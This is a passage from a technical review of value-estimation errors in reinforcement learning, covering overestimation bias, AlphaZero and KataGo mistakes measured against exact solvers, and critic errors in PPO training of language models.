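van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, adapted the method to DQN, a program that learned to play Atari games from the screen image. DQN already kept an older copy of its network to make training more stable, so they had the current network pick the action and the older copy supply its value. They trained both versions six times on each of the six games they show in detail. DQN's estimates ended up well above the rewards its best policy actually earned, while the new version's were much closer. In two games with extreme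 overestimation, DQN's scores fell when the overestimation began. The new version also scored much higher on several games, which is good evidence that the overestimates had been harming play.

Van Hasselt and colleagues also showed that overestimation doesn't require noisy data. They fitted a curve to each of ten actions with the same true value, using exact values at slightly different sets of points. The highest of the ten curves was above the true value almost everywhere. More flexible curves passed through all the points but were further off between them, which made the overestimation worse.

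Double estimators can cause the opposite error, underestimation. Suppose one action is worth 1 and another 0, and the first estimator picks the wrong one 20% of the time. Even if the second estimator is accurate, the average target is 0.8 instead of 1. *Revisiting Overestimation Bias Problem of Q-learning* (2026) describes several methods meant to avoid both errors, including one that averages several estimates and one that adds a second source of values to limit the underestimation.

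### Actions missing from the data

A program that learns by trial and error can correct some of its overestimates by trying the overrated action, getting a poor result and lowering the estimate. In offline reinforcement learning, the program has only a fixed log of past decisions, which contains no results for actions that nobody tried.

Suppose three actions appear often in the log and have a true value of 0.50, with estimates that are off by at most 0.02. Seven others never appear and have a true value of 0.40, with estimates that may be off by up to 0.20 in either direction. If the errors are independent and uniform, the highest estimate among the untried actions averages 0.55, and the greedy choice is an untried action at least 79% of the time. In a test on the log, errors would be no more than 0.02, because the log includes only actions that people had tried.

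Melo, Meyn and Ribeiro (2008) proved in *An Analysis of Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* that Q-learning with linear estimators converges if the policy that collects the data provides enough information about the actions a greedy program would choose. This condition becomes stricter as γ approaches 1, and they conclude that when future rewards matter a lot, the data can be trusted only for greedy policies close to the one that collected it. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and they note that practical problems will rarely meet it.

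The usual remedy is to make the estimates pessimistic about unfamiliar actions. Conservative Q-learning, a well-known method of this kind, adds a term to the training loss that lowers the values of actions with high estimates and raises the values of actions in the log. In the example, subtracting 0.20 from the estimate for every untried action would bring them all to 0.40 or less, so the program would always choose a familiar action.

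Pessimism can also make a program miss good options. If one of the untried actions were really worth 0.60, the program with the penalty would choose it less than a quarter of the time. The right size for the penalty can't be determined from the log alone, because the log contains no results for the untried actions.

### Shared errors in Watson's bets

Watson chose among a hundred or more possible bets, many of them nearly equal in value. The network's errors on similar bets are almost identical, because a bet of $6,000 and one of $6,100 lead to almost identical scores. This limits maximisation bias between neighbouring bets, which would be strong if the errors were independent. Over a wider range, however, the errors can rise steadily with bet size, so that the network overvalues larger bets by more.

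As an invented example, suppose the best bet is $6,000, and a bet d thousand dollars away from it has 0.1 × d² percentage points less equity. Suppose also that the network's error is zero at $6,000 and rises by 0.5 points for each extra $1,000. The error stays within 1.25 points between $3,500 and $8,500, but the network's highest estimate is at $8,500, where the bet has 0.625 points less equity than the best one.

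If we replace the tilt with independent errors of up to 1.25 points at each multiple of $100, the greedy choice is usually within $1,000 of the best bet and is as likely to be too small as too large. It loses only about 0.05 points on average. Both kinds of error make the chosen bet look about 1.2 points better than it is, but the loss from the tilt is more than ten times as large, and the tilt always moves the bet in the same direction.

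The evidence from Watson fits a tilt better than independent errors. Tesauro and colleagues found that the endgame bets were systematically too large, whereas independent errors of equal size would have made some bets too large and others too small. The large endgame losses also disappeared in the Game 2 network, which had the lockout input. That input can correct a shared misjudgement about lockouts, but there is no obvious reason it would remove independent errors.

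Maximisation bias may still have contributed. Very large bets can lead to scores that were rare in training, where errors are probably larger, and a greedy choice favours options with large errors. The researchers gave no separate figure for this effect. Using a second network to check the first one's choices, as in Double Q-learning, would have reduced this bias but done little about the tilt, because a network with the same inputs and training would probably have smoothed over the same lockout thresholds.

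## Regions where game-playing networks are measurably wrong

Tesauro and colleagues checked Watson's bets with rollouts, which relied on the same models of opponents as the network. Some games allow a stricter test because a computer can work backwards from the finished positions and label each earlier one as won, lost or drawn with perfect play. Most such tests use AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi and Go from the rules alone, or open-source programs built on the same method.

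### How AlphaZero uses its value estimates

AlphaZero's network has two outputs. The policy gives each legal move a probability, and the value estimates the result on a scale from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). Before moving, the program runs a Monte Carlo tree search. Each simulation follows a line of play from the current position s to a new position, which the network then evaluates. At every step along the way, the search picks the move a with the highest

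Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

Q is the average of the values found so far after that move, P is the policy's probability for the move, N counts visits, and c is a constant. The second term makes the search more likely to try moves that the policy favours and that it has rarely visited. This term shrinks as visits accumulate, so in a long search the value estimates matter more than the policy. The program normally plays the most visited move.

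AlphaZero trains its value estimates on the final results of games against itself. This is Monte Carlo regression, so bootstrapping can't be the source of its errors. But AlphaZero makes mistakes in those games, so an estimate can accurately predict their results and still differ from the result under perfect play. A comparison with exact answers counts this difference as an error, along with any error in predicting the results of AlphaZero's own games.

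### Tic-tac-toe and its larger relatives

In *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*, Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023) trained AlphaZero on 500,000 games of tic-tac-toe, then checked the value it assigned to every legal position, of which there are fewer than 6,000. With search, the program played optimally, but its values were badly wrong in some positions. It sometimes confidently predicted a loss where it had a winning move. In some of these positions, the policy chose the winning move anyway.

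The errors were largest in positions that training had visited rarely or never. The average squared error there was 1.44, while a program that predicted a draw in every position would never have a squared error above 1. In about 4% of all positions, the squared error was above 3, close to the maximum of 4. These extreme errors disappeared when the researchers started the training games from random positions instead of the empty board. The network was therefore flexible enough for the task but had been trained on too few positions from some regions.

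The researchers could not check every position in 4×4 tic-tac-toe or Connect Four. Instead, they had a trained program play 100,000 games against itself, always making the move it rated worst, and looked for large value errors near the end of the games. They found 10,241 such positions in 4×4 tic-tac-toe, with an average squared error of 2.63, and 52,768 in Connect Four, with an average of 2.36. Three separately trained networks misjudged the 4×4 positions, so the errors were not specific to one training run. These averages describe positions selected for their errors and do not measure how common such positions are.

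Grupen and colleagues then changed the training in two ways. They chose some moves with the value output instead of the search, and for each position in the training data they added the rotated, mirrored or colour-swapped version whose value was most inconsistent with the original's. The average error on the selected positions fell to 1.20 on the 4×4 board and 1.29 in Connect Four. This is about half the original error but still larger than the error from calling every position a draw.

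### Connect Four and Chomp

In *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, Kong, Ram and Yu (2026) used exact solvers for Connect Four and Chomp to score AlphaZero's moves rather than its values. In Chomp, players take turns choosing a square on a rectangular board and removing it along with everything below it and to its right. Whoever takes the poisoned top-left square loses.

In the example games on square Chomp boards, AlphaZero made every winning move. On these boards, the first player can win simply by taking the square diagonally next to the poisoned one, which leaves two arms of equal length, and then copying each of the opponent's moves on the other arm. Boards of 9×10 and 10×11 squares lack this symmetry. On them, AlphaZero's first move was wrong in all 60 test games, and it found a winning move in only 61% and 47%, respectively, of the positions that had one. Its play became reliable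 only after most of the board was gone.

The worst errors in Chomp come early in the game, whereas Watson's came near the end. Chomp has no randomness to blur the early values, and near the end a search can reach the actual result instead of relying on the network's estimate.

In Connect Four, AlphaZero chose one of the solver's best moves 78.5% of the time in full games and 59% of the time in 56 randomly generated positions. The solver ranks a fast win above a slow one, so some of the moves counted as mistakes may still have preserved a win. AlphaZero was also trained on only 14,000 games. Grupen and colleagues used 7.5 million, and their program learned to win as first player, so a lack of training could explain part of the gap.

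To address this, Kong and colleagues added a term to the training loss that rewarded the policy for agreeing with the solver. They did not change the search or the value output's targets.

| Game | Best moves in full games, standard | Best moves in full games, with solver's help | Games without a mistake, with solver's help | Best moves from random positions, with solver's help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
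| Chomp 9×10 | 60.9% | 94.8% | 34 of 60 | 34 of 34 |
| Chomp 10×11 | 47.4% | 100% | 60 of 60 | 29 of 35 |
| Connect Four | 78.5% | 84.9% | 0 of 60 | 43 of 56 |

The extra term fixed most of the errors in Chomp, but in Connect Four it only delayed the first mistake from the first two moves to about the sixth. On the 10×11 board, the program played 60 perfect games from the normal start but made mistakes in six of 35 random positions. It had learned more about the positions that its own good play led to than about the others.

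The games also show how self-play can produce wrong value targets. In Connect Four, the standard program went on to win from 117 of the 814 positions that were lost against perfect play, because it was playing itself and the other side failed to use its winning advantage. If such a game enters the training data, the network learns that the lost position is good. The solver's help did not prevent these wins, which came from 14% of the lost positions without it and 17% with it.

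### Nim and the parity problem

In Nim, players take turns removing any number of counters from one heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. Players can work out who should win by writing the heap sizes in binary, one under another, and counting the ones in each column. If every count is even, the player to move loses against perfect play. Otherwise, that player can win by making every count even. From heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, for example, the winning move is to take the whole heap of nine.

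In *Impartial Games*, Zhou and Riis (2022) trained an AlphaZero-style program on boards with five, six and seven heaps. They measured how often the value output had the right sign, positive for won positions and negative for lost ones. The sign was right in 90% of positions with five heaps, just over 60% with six, and about 50% with seven.

These figures should be compared with the score of a program that calls every position won, rather than with a coin toss. On the five-heap board, whatever the sizes of the first four heaps, exactly one of the ten possible sizes for the last heap makes every count even, and so makes the position lost for the player to move. The other 90% of positions are won, so the program would score 90%. On seven heaps it would score about 94%. The five-heap result is therefore weaker evidence of learning than it appears, and the seven-heap result is much worse than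 the program's score.

Zhou and Riis blame parity, which is whether a count is odd or even. Changing a single counter can reverse the answer, and if even a small part of the board is hidden, the rest gives no indication of it. But in chess or Go, half the board usually gives some indication of who is ahead. Parity is an extreme case of the rapidly varying functions that networks learn slowly because of spectral bias.

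Two control experiments support this explanation, though neither settles whether it holds for values. In one, Zhou and Riis replaced the network with lookup tables and kept everything else the same. The tables found the best move in about 80% of five-heap positions, roughly twice as often as the network, but their values were hardly more accurate. In the other, each player could take counters only from their own heaps, so the best strategy was to remove one counter at a time. The program learned this within ten rounds of training. Playing this game well doesn't require computing parity, but the game is also far simpler in every other way.

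Search can fail even when the value estimate is right. With heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, the only winning move is to take seven counters from the heap of nine, but the policy assigned 97.4% probability to taking eight. The value output correctly rated that move as terrible, but the policy had given the winning move so little weight that it received only about nine of more than four million simulations.

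Giving the network earlier positions as input can help. According to Queen Mary University of London's *NIM*, a network that also receives the previous position can learn to restore the even counts from the change between the two. Kong and colleagues gave a network the three most recent positions on rectangular Chomp boards, but its play did not improve. They point out that a Nim move changes one heap, whereas a Chomp move can remove a large block and change what is possible across the board.

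### Chess endgames

Chess is unsolved, but tablebases hold the exact result of every position with up to seven pieces. Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, used tablebases to test Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. They counted a move as a mistake only if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss. The table gives the results for a strong 2021 network on endgames in which each side has a king and one other piece.

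| Other pieces | Positions | Mistakes without search | Mistakes with 400 simulations | Mistakes with 1,600 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen against queen | 2,055,004 | 3,075 | 36 | 6 |
| Queen against rook | 1,579,833 | 4,011 | 46 | 1 |
| Rook against rook | 2,429,734 | 252 | 0 | 0 |
| Pawn against pawn | 4,733,080 | 20,884 | 423 | 52 |
| Pawn against queen | 4,320,585 | 6,132 | 13 | 4 |
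| Pawn against rook | 5,514,997 | 13,227 | 196 | 26 |

Without search, the policy's first choice was a mistake in 0.23% of these positions. A search of 1,600 simulations left 89 mistakes in more than 20 million positions. This is the best evidence that search can make up for a network's errors.

Without search, the network erred in 2% of drawn positions in queen against rook, where draws are rare, but in only 0.15% of won ones. Haque and colleagues also grouped positions by their distance from checkmate and found that the network did worst at distances with few positions, even when those distances were short. This fits the finding from tic-tac-toe that rare positions have the largest errors, although the researchers counted positions in the tablebases and did not measure how often they came up in training. When the program searched with 400 simulations, it solved the positions close to checkmate,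 however rare they were, and its remaining mistakes were all in longer endgames.

Haque's 2021 master's thesis, also titled *On the Road to Perfection?*, extended the test to a harder endgame, king, queen and rook against king and queen. In a sample of 830,716 positions, the error rate was 1.86% without search and 0.03% with 1,600 simulations. The program again did worst on drawn positions, where its error rate after the longest search was about ten times the rate for won positions. Distance from checkmate alone did not make a position difficult. In the longest win in this endgame, 131 single moves from mate, the program picked a winning move immediately and kept to it.

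### When search overturns a correct move

In a few endgame positions, the policy's first choice was correct and search replaced it with a mistake. Haque traces this to the value output. In one pawn endgame, the policy gave a slightly higher probability to a pawn move that wins, but the value output rated that move at 0.11 and a king move that only draws at 0.15. The search chose the king move until it had run about 2,700 simulations. By then it had reached enough of the positions after both pawns had become queens, which the network correctly valued at over 0.99.

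The most persistent example comes from a single search in the five-piece endgame. The search ranked a winning move first for the first 36 simulations, then ranked moves that only draw above it until it had run 80,187. The network's values for positions after the winning moves were too low relative to those after the drawing moves. Averaging over more of these positions did not remove this regional error, because they shared it. More simulations helped only once they reached positions that the network evaluated correctly.

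Zhou and Riis describe a similar failure in a game between Leela and Stockfish, another leading chess engine. Leela had a forced checkmate in five moves but examined more than a million positions without finding it. Conventional engines use alpha-beta search, which skips only moves it can prove irrelevant, and Zhou and Riis note that it would typically find such a mate almost at once.

*Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?* (Sadmine, Husna and Müller, 2023) later compared the two engines on endgames where errors are more common, such as those in which one side has an extra pawn and the other a stronger extra piece. It measured the average loss in hundredths of a pawn, which shows how serious the wrong moves are, whereas Haque and colleagues counted every change of result equally.

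### Half-point endgames in Go

KataGo is the strongest open-source Go program, and many professional players study with it. Husna and Müller (2025), in *Analysing KATAGO*, tested it on late endgames that an exact solver can handle because the remaining areas of play are independent. The hardest were 22 published puzzles in which White can win by half a point. Losing a single point reverses the result, so the true value drops from a win to a loss between almost every good move and a slightly worse one.

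KataGo's strong network solved 58% of these puzzles without search and 74% with a search of 100 positions. On 126 easier positions, taken from perfectly played games, it solved 94% without search and 98% with it. When it played these easier positions out against the solver, searching 500 positions per move, it kept the win in 90.8% of them.

As Husna and Müller repeatedly doubled the search, up to 102,400 positions, the strong network's success rate rose and then fell. In one puzzle, KataGo never gave any move more than a 40% chance of winning, which was far too low for the move that wins. In another, it found a winning move after about 1,600 positions but later switched to a losing one, because it also gave the losing moves high chances of winning. The researchers found that KataGo had trouble with long corridors, where several moves have similar values, and often preferred a simple capture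 worth slightly less.

### KataGo and cyclic groups

KataGo's best-known weakness is a much larger error that appears well before the endgame. A player loses a connected group of stones when the opponent fills every empty point next to it. KataGo usually estimates a group's safety extremely well, but it can badly overestimate the safety of a cyclic group, one whose stones form a closed loop.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), a team led by Tony Wang and Adam Gleave exposed a weakness in KataGo by training a second program specifically to beat it. According to Husna and Müller's summary, the second program won over 99% of games when KataGo used no search and more than 97% when it used some. KataGo typically estimated a high chance of winning until shortly before it lost a group of stones. Even with ten million simulations per move, far more than in a normal game, KataGo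 lost most of its games.

The attacking program was a poor Go player that lost to amateurs, so its wins came from one region of the game. Human experts could carry out the same strategy without a computer. It also worked against other strong Go programs, so separately trained programs shared the mistake, just as the same positions fooled three tic-tac-toe networks.

KataGo's developers responded by adding positions with cyclic groups to its training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, from 2024, Tom Tseng and colleagues tested this defence and two others: training KataGo against a series of new attackers, and replacing its convolutional network with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly instead of combining information from small neighbourhoods step by step. Some of the defences stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three versions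 in most games. Most of the successful new attacks still involved cyclic groups. The added training had corrected the examples it contained without teaching the network a general rule for loops, and the transformer's losses suggest that the convolutional design was not the only cause of the weakness.

### Rare regions and who controls them

Much of this evidence comes from positions that rarely occur in normal play. AlphaZero's worst values in tic-tac-toe did not make it lose games, and few Go games between people contain a large cyclic group. Suppose a program wins 60% of its games, and one game in 10,000 enters a region where it always loses. The region lowers its win rate by less than a hundredth of a percentage point, so a developer could reasonably use the training time for something else. If an opponent can steer half of all games into the same region, the win rate falls to about 30%.

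A strong player can sometimes avoid positions it can't judge correctly. Zhou and Riis call a program a champion if it gets the best result from the normal start, and an expert if it plays correctly from any legal position. Their example is a Nim board with one heap of two counters and 100 heaps of one. The first player wins by taking the heap of two, and every move after that removes one counter. A program that has memorised the opening move will win every time, even if it can't judge most other positions on the board.

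This protection depends on the player having enough control over the game to avoid the regions where its network is wrong. KataGo's attackers forced it into such a region, and Watson could not avoid the endgame because every *Jeopardy!* game has one.

A rare region can also become common with no opponent involved, when a program moves to a different kind of position. In *Deep Dive on Checkers Endgame Data*, Wang, Müller and Schaeffer trained networks on the exact results of checkers endgames. On positions with the same numbers of pieces as in training, the best network was right 95% of the time, and most of its errors were on drawn positions. A network trained on four-piece positions was right on only about 83% of six-piece positions, and one trained on five-piece positions did equally well on seven-piece positions. Looking one move ahead barely helped on the six-piece positions and reduced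 accuracy to 81% on the seven-piece ones.

Training on more data from one region can make a network less accurate in another. A network trained on positions with two to five pieces judged 80% of seven-piece positions correctly. Adding six-piece positions to its training lowered this to 75%. The researchers explain that six-piece positions with three pieces on each side are usually draws, while in five- and seven-piece positions one side has an extra piece and usually wins.

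To repair each network, the researchers retrained only its last layers on seven-piece positions, and accuracy rose above 94% after one pass through the data. They knew which positions had changed and had the exact answer for each. KataGo's developers knew of one kind of position to correct but had no complete list of its variations.

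## Value estimators in the training of language models

Researchers use rollouts by a language model to estimate the value of a half-finished answer to a mathematics problem, because no solver can label it as won or lost. These rollouts show that the critics used in training language models also make errors in particular regions, and that these errors can change what the models learn.

### Partial answers as states

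A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the question plus everything written so far, and the action is the next token. Usually the only reward comes at the end, when a program checks the final answer and gives 1 if right and 0 if wrong. Without discounting, the value of a partial answer is therefore the probability that the model will reach the right answer from there.

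Many developers train language models with proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, in which a critic estimates the value of every partial answer. The critic is usually a copy of a language model that outputs one number instead of a choice of next token. PPO uses it to calculate each token's advantage, which is how much better the token is than the model's average choice at that point. No reward arrives before the end, so for every token but the last, the advantage is the change in value from the state s before the token to the state s′ after it:

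A = V(s′) − V(s)

Training makes tokens with positive advantages more likely and tokens with negative advantages less likely. Errors in the critic can reverse the signs of these advantages. Suppose a partial answer has a 60% chance of success, a sound next step would raise it to 80%, and a mistaken one would lower it to 30%. The true advantages are +0.20 and −0.30. If the critic estimates 0.60 for the partial answer, 0.55 after the sound step and 0.65 after the mistaken one, the advantages become −0.05 and +0.05, and training reinforces the mistaken step. As with bets, an equal error in all three estimates would cancel out.

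In practice, PPO usually adds up the estimated changes over many tokens. If δ₀ is the change at the current token, δ₁ the change at the next one, and so on, the estimated advantage is

δ₀ + λδ₁ + λ²δ₂ + …

The last term compares the actual reward with the critic's final estimate. With λ = 0, the advantage is just the current change. With λ = 1, the later estimates cancel, leaving R − V̂(s), the final reward minus the estimate at the current state. A smaller λ gives the critic more influence. At λ = 0.95, a common setting, the final reward has a weight of only about 0.6% in the advantage of a token 100 places before the end.

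### A critic that looked well trained

In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2025) tested the critic of a seven-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics problems. At each reasoning step, they had the model finish the answer 256 times and used the success rate as the true value. They counted an estimate as correct if it was within 0.05 of this rate. The critic's accuracy started low and reached only 65% by the end of training. It often rated nearly hopeless partial answers as good, and ones nearly certain to succeed as bad.

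The critic was even less useful for comparing steps. Kazemnejad and colleagues sampled five possible next steps from the same point and checked whether the critic gave the best one the highest value. For most of training, it did so about as often as a random choice would.

The critic's errors also grew as the answer went on. Kazemnejad and colleagues suggest that early steps resemble the training data, so the critic can rely on memorised values, while later steps are more varied. They did not test this explanation. Estimates from a few continuations instead became more accurate later in the answer, when less remained to be decided.

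Explained variance, the usual measure of a critic's quality, showed none of this. It is the share of the variation in final rewards that the critic predicts, and it was between 0.7 and 0.9 across the experiments. A critic can score this well just by distinguishing easy problems from hard ones. Suppose the model solves half of the problems 95% of the time and the other half 5% of the time. A critic that outputs 0.95 or 0.05 for each problem, and never changes its estimate during an answer, has an explained variance of 0.81 even though its estimates contain no information about which steps helped.

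To test whether better value estimates would improve training, Kazemnejad and colleagues replaced PPO's critic with the average result of nine continuations from each step. Their method, VinePPO, reached higher accuracy than PPO with both models they trained. With the larger model, each VinePPO update took up to twice as long, but VinePPO matched PPO's best result with about a third as many updates and in two-thirds of the time. Because the two methods differed only in their value estimates, this is good evidence that the critic's errors had impaired training.

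### Low values at the start of the answer

*What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan, Yue and colleagues, 2025) reports a different error in a 32-billion-parameter model that wrote long chains of reasoning. Soon after PPO training began, the model's answers became much shorter and its accuracy fell. The program that checked the answers scored only the final result, so it was not an obvious cause of the shortening. The researchers therefore examined the advantages and found that they were too high for early tokens.

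The cause was that the critic had been initialized from a reward model, which is a common practice. A reward model learns to score complete answers, and it tends to give an unfinished answer a low score because it is unfinished, even if the language model is likely to complete it correctly. The score rises as the answer grows, and PPO treats each rise as progress. If the estimate rises by 0.001 per token while the true value stays the same, then at λ = 0.95 the errors add up to an advantage about 0.02 too high for every token far from the end.

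Yuan and colleagues conclude that the inflated advantages taught the model to write shorter answers, although they don't explain in detail how high early advantages lead it to stop sooner. Before starting PPO, they froze the language model, had it write answers, and trained the critic on the final results. After this step, called critic warm-up or value pretraining, the answers no longer collapsed in length, which supports their conclusion. More warm-up wasn't always better. After 100 steps of PPO, models whose critics had trained for 50, 100 and 150 steps solved 20.6%, 30.1% and 25.1% of problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition.

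Yuan and colleagues also changed how the critic learned during PPO. With λ = 0.95 in its training targets, almost none of the final reward reached the early tokens, and the critic learned mainly from its own estimates. They set λ to 1 for the critic and kept 0.95 for the language model's advantages. Together, the changes raised the AIME score from 5.6% to 41.9%.

The errors in these two experiments were in opposite parts of the answer. The error in the early tokens went in one direction and had a known cause, and training on final results before PPO largely removed it. The later errors in VinePPO's comparison went in both directions and persisted in a critic with high explained variance, so a longer warm-up might not have helped. If Kazemnejad and colleagues are right about memorisation, that critic needed more varied examples of late steps.

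A critic that starts from random weights can harm training even sooner. Beechey, Yuen and colleagues (2026), in *Darwin Mobile Agent*, trained a model to operate phone apps, with rewards between 0 and 1. A randomly initialised critic could output values outside this range, and without warm-up the model's performance collapsed immediately. Warm-up prevented the collapse, but so did starting the critic at 0.1 for every state, an inaccurate estimate that does not favour one token over another.

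Pardo and colleagues advise bootstrapping when something outside the task cuts an episode short, but how well this works depends on the critic's accuracy. Beechey and colleagues also found an exception to this advice. When a phone crashed or lost its connection, counting the remaining value as zero led to faster learning and higher success rates than using the critic's estimate.

### A mistake that the critic rated as progress

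*TPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the model correctly wrote that sin²x = 0 and then claimed that the only solution was x = 0, although every multiple of π is a solution. Continuations from before and after the claim showed that the chance of a right answer fell by 0.992, while the critic's estimate rose by 0.036.

To see how common such errors were, Wang and colleagues took 512 answers at each of five points in training and estimated the true value at nine places in each answer, using 128 continuations per place. From one place to the next, the critic's estimate moved in the same direction as the true value 50.3% of the time at the first check and 45.9% at the last, when it was wrong slightly more often than right. The two figures come from different answers because the language model had changed in between. They also exclude intervals with no measurable change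 in value, which were more common later in training.

The proposed critic, TPPO, updates its estimate with each token of the answer. By Bayes' rule, each token multiplies the odds of success by the token's probability in answers that succeed divided by its probability in answers that fail. If the chance of success is 50% and the next token is twice as likely in successful answers as in failed ones, the odds go from 1:1 to 2:1 and the chance rises to 67%. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so TPPO outputs one number per token, adds up the numbers so far, and converts the total into a probability. It learns only from final results and needs no extra continuations.

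With TPPO, average scores on seven sets of mathematics problems rose from 34.6% to 41.6% for a four-billion-parameter model and from 37.5% to 45.9% for an eight-billion-parameter model. The critic's accuracy in predicting direction improved much less. When Wang and colleagues trained both kinds of critic on answers from the same fixed language model, with the same loss, the ordinary critic got the direction right 50.7% of the time and the TPPO critic 52.7%. Counting only changes larger than one standard error, the figures were 51.1% and 53.9%. When the language models were learning too, the gap was larger, at 3.9 to 6.8 percentage points over the last four checks.

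Such a small improvement could accompany much better scores partly because the main experiments used λ = 1. The advantage is then R − V̂(s), so the level of each estimate matters as well as its direction of change. TPPO's advantages had the right sign 15 to 20 percentage points more often than PPO's in the later checks. Part of this gain probably comes from keeping the estimates between 0 and 1. An ordinary critic can output 1.1 for a promising partial answer. PPO then discourages the tokens that follow, even if the answer turns out to be right.

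A control shows that the range explains at most part of TPPO's advantage over standard PPO. An ordinary critic with the same limits and loss as TPPO did better than standard PPO but worse than TPPO. The loss also mattered, because TPPO deteriorated early in training when it used squared error instead.

### Training without a critic

Many developers have dropped the critic instead of repairing it. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) has the model answer the same question several times and uses the average reward as the baseline. In its simplest form, if two of eight answers are right, the average is 0.25, so every token in the right answers gets an advantage of +0.75 and every token in the wrong ones gets −0.25. This saves the memory and computing time a critic needs, and the baseline can't be wrong about just one part of an answer. But a mistake the model later corrected gets the same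 credit as the correction, and if the answers are all right or all wrong, the model learns nothing from them.

Supporters of critics argue that critics could do better if developers trained them properly. *VAPO* (Yue, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) combined critic warm-up with several other changes to PPO. One was to adjust λ to the length of the answer, so that each token's advantage depends mainly on the next 5% or so of the answer. The table compares mathematics scores from three sets of experiments.

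| Experiments | GRPO | PPO with an ordinary critic | PPO with a repaired critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues, 32 billion parameters | 35.8% | 5.6% | 41.9% |
| Yue and colleagues, 32 billion parameters | 47% | 5% | 60% |
| Wang and colleagues, 8 billion parameters | 38.5% | 37.5% | 45.9% |
| Wang and colleagues, 4 billion parameters | 35.4% | 34.6% | 41.6% |
| Wang and colleagues, Llama model with 3 billion parameters | 19.0% | 16.3% | 19.9% |

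The repaired critic had the highest score in every row, but each team was testing its own method. VAPO's lead also depended on changes unrelated to the critic. Without a looser limit on how much an update could raise a token's probability, VAPO scored 46%, while DAPO, a refined method without a critic, scored 50%. Removing the warm-up lowered VAPO's score much more, to 11%. When Wang and colleagues ran VAPO on their own smaller models, it scored 37.6% and 32.0%, slightly below GRPO both times.

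The case for a critic may be stronger when each attempt takes a lot of computation. In *T1*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a 122-billion-parameter model on computer tasks that could take more than 300 commands. GRPO must repeat each task several times and wait for the slowest attempt, while PPO can use the same computation to attempt different tasks. PPO raised the share of test tasks solved from 49.4% to 64.0%. GRPO solved 51.7% both times it was tested, but those tests came after only 10 and 20 updates, and the PPO run was much longer.

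Yang and colleagues also found that warm-up made a large difference to the critic. In a run without it, explained variance began at −33.6, meaning that subtracting the critic's estimates made the rewards about 35 times as variable. In a run with warm-up, which used different tasks and rewards, explained variance settled between 0.71 and 0.86. A better critic did not always produce a better language model, however. In smaller trial runs, a higher learning rate made the critic's explained variance positive after 30 steps instead of 50, but the language model's rewards stayed the same.

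### Noise without bias

An inaccurate critic does not necessarily teach a language model the wrong steps. If λ = 1, the critic's estimate is only a baseline, a number that depends on the partial answer so far and not on the next token. Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026) explain in *LE CRITIQUE* that such a baseline can make updates noisier but does not bias them.

To see why, let π(a) be the probability of token a after a given partial answer, and b the baseline there. An update moves the weights along ∇log π(a), the direction that makes the chosen token more likely, multiplied by the advantage. The baseline's average contribution has a size of

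Σ π(a) · ∇log π(a) · b = b · ∇Σ π(a) = b · ∇1 = 0

The first step uses the identity π · ∇log π = ∇π. The rest follows because the probabilities always add up to 1, so changing the weights cannot change their sum.

The noise can still be large. Suppose the true value is 0.9 and the critic's estimate is 0.1. A right answer gets an advantage of 0.9 instead of 0.1, and a wrong one gets −0.1 instead of −0.9. The difference between right and wrong is still 1, so the average update is the same, but the average squared advantage is 0.73 instead of 0.09, so training needs many more answers to learn as much. TPPO's higher scores at λ = 1 suggest that this can matter a great deal in practice.

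The reply does not apply to smaller values of λ, because the advantage then also includes estimates for the states after the chosen token, and errors in these estimates depend on the token. Yuan and colleagues argue that any value function can be used at λ = 0.95 without adding bias, but their derivation removes only the estimate at the current state. The later estimates remain, and through them a critic with low early values could push the model towards short answers.

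Avoiding this bias altogether isn't always best. When Yuan and colleagues varied the λ used to compute the language model's advantages, λ = 0.99 gave an AIME score of 41.9%, compared with 29.4% for λ = 1. Venkatraman and colleagues found higher rewards on a set of reasoning puzzles with λ = 0.999888 than with λ = 1. At that setting, the first token of an 8,192-token answer still receives 40% of the final reward signal.

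### Giving the critic more information

Another way to reduce the noise is to give the critic information that the language model doesn't have. Venkatraman and colleagues call such a critic a privileged value function. The extra information might be the correct answer, or the model's other attempts at the same question and their rewards. At λ = 1, this adds no bias as long as the information doesn't depend on the token being evaluated. This condition allows a reference solution but rules out the result of the answer in progress, which depends on that token.

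In tests on a four-billion-parameter model, the privileged critic did best in all four settings. The gain was largest in Sudoku, where an ordinary critic did worse than the group average. Judging a partly filled grid without the solution requires solving much of the puzzle, while a critic that has the solution only needs to compare the grid with it. The lockout input in Watson's Game 2 network helped in a similar way.

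For tasks without a reference solution, Venkatraman and colleagues also tried a weighted average of the critic's estimate and the average reward of the model's other attempts. The weight on the critic starts at zero and rises if the critic proves better at predicting rewards. The weighted average did better than the ordinary critic on all four tasks, but in Sudoku it did worse than the average reward alone. They ran each method only two or three times per task and did not account for the extra computation the critic requires.

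### How far the comparison with over-betting goes

The collapse towards short answers arose in much the same way as Watson's over-betting. In both cases, a rule that relied on differences between estimates turned a regional error into a consistent bias towards one kind of action.

Unlike Watson's network, which determined each bet directly, a critic never chooses a token. It influences the language model only during training, but the effects of its mistakes remain in the model's weights after developers no longer need it. IBM's researchers could correct Watson's next endgame bet by replacing the network with rollouts, but replacing a critic after training would not bring back the long answers.

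The errors can also prevent their own correction. During PPO, the critic learns from answers that the language model is currently writing. Once those answers become short, the critic has few long ones from which to learn that long answers are worth more than it estimated. Watson's bets did not affect its network's later estimates, because the network had finished learning before it played.

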